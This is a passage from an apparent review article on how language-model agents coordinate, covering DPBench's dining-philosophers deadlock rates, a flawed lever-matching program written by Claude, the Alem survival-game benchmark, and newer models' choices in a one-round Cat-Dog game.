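Agents may also have to act at the same moment, before they can respond to each other's plans. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat and the game deadlocks. When the agents chose at the same time without talking, 25 percent of games deadlocked with GPT-5.2 and 90 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13 percent for agents that acted at random.

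The researchers then let the Gemini agents exchange messages before each action. One round of messages made almost no difference, and 87 percent of games deadlocked, but three rounds prevented deadlock in all 20 games. With one round, the agents can all announce the same plan and then change it in the same way. More rounds let them settle on different plans. Even then, they did what they had announced only 76 percent of the time.

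Deadlock also disappeared when agents had instructions to wait a turn or two at random, or to pick up the forks in the opposite order from their neighbours. Copies of one model need a difference like this to avoid making the same choice, as identical players do in the lever game.

A program that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for Hayler and colleagues can fail to coordinate two players. The players have ten rounds to match on one of five levers, and each sees the levers numbered in a different random order. Both start with the lever they see as number 1. After a miss, a player switches to its partner's lever if it sees that lever as higher-numbered than its own, and otherwise stays. If the first round is a miss, each sees the other on a higher number, so they swap levers. Each then sees the other on number 1, so both stay put and miss every remaining round.

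Two copies of this program can therefore match only if they start on the same lever, so they average 2 points. Claude's programs averaged 2.3 points with their own copies but 9.2 with programs from other Claude runs, the average for a pair in which one player copies and the other stays. When GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast chose each lever during play, they averaged 7.2 and 6.1 points with their own copies. The fastest rule for five levers would earn about 8.7.

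Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (June 2026) that long tasks add further demands. Their benchmark, Alem, is a survival game in which agents explore, make tools and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act together or one after another, and agents can send messages to the whole team.

The 13 models averaged about 6 percent of the maximum score. At the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8 percent of the reward for ordinary tasks and 17.5 percent of the reward for coordination. GPT-5.4 did nearly as well on ordinary tasks, at 11.8 percent, but earned only 4.2 percent of the coordination reward.

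Communication contributed more to coordination than memory or reasoning did. In a first test, mixed teams scored close to the average of their models' same-model teams, so working with a different model did not seem to cause much extra trouble. However, these agents could use ordinary language, and they could fail at such a complex game for many other reasons. Alem therefore shows that agents' skill at a task can differ from their skill at coordination, but it provides less evidence about how they form a code.

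### What may have changed with newer models

The failure rates in the maze and dining-table tasks come from 2025 models, and newer models may do much better. The underlying problems, ambiguous messages and identical agents making identical choices, don't depend on how new the model is.

Hayler and colleagues tested three newer models as Alice in the one-round Cat-Dog game, where removing the barrier is the safe choice. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 removed it 74 percent of the time, Grok 4.5 49 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 11 percent. GPT-5.2 had removed it about 75 percent of the time, so newer models were not consistently better. At the lowest reasoning setting, Opus 5 never removed the barrier.

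Choices in a one-round game may not predict how the models would perform in a longer one. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely made the safe choice, yet its programs worked well with strangers in the test-time kitchens. Chirra and colleagues attribute such results to stronger models, and they also let the models test and revise their programs.

The models in *Sanzaru* are recent, but they were not the strongest available. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which wrote some of the best kitchen programs, did not play in any of these tests. Some of the models that did play could have done better with more time to reason. Qwen 3.8 Flash won 20 percent of games without extended reasoning, 31 percent with a limited amount and 60 percent with no limit.
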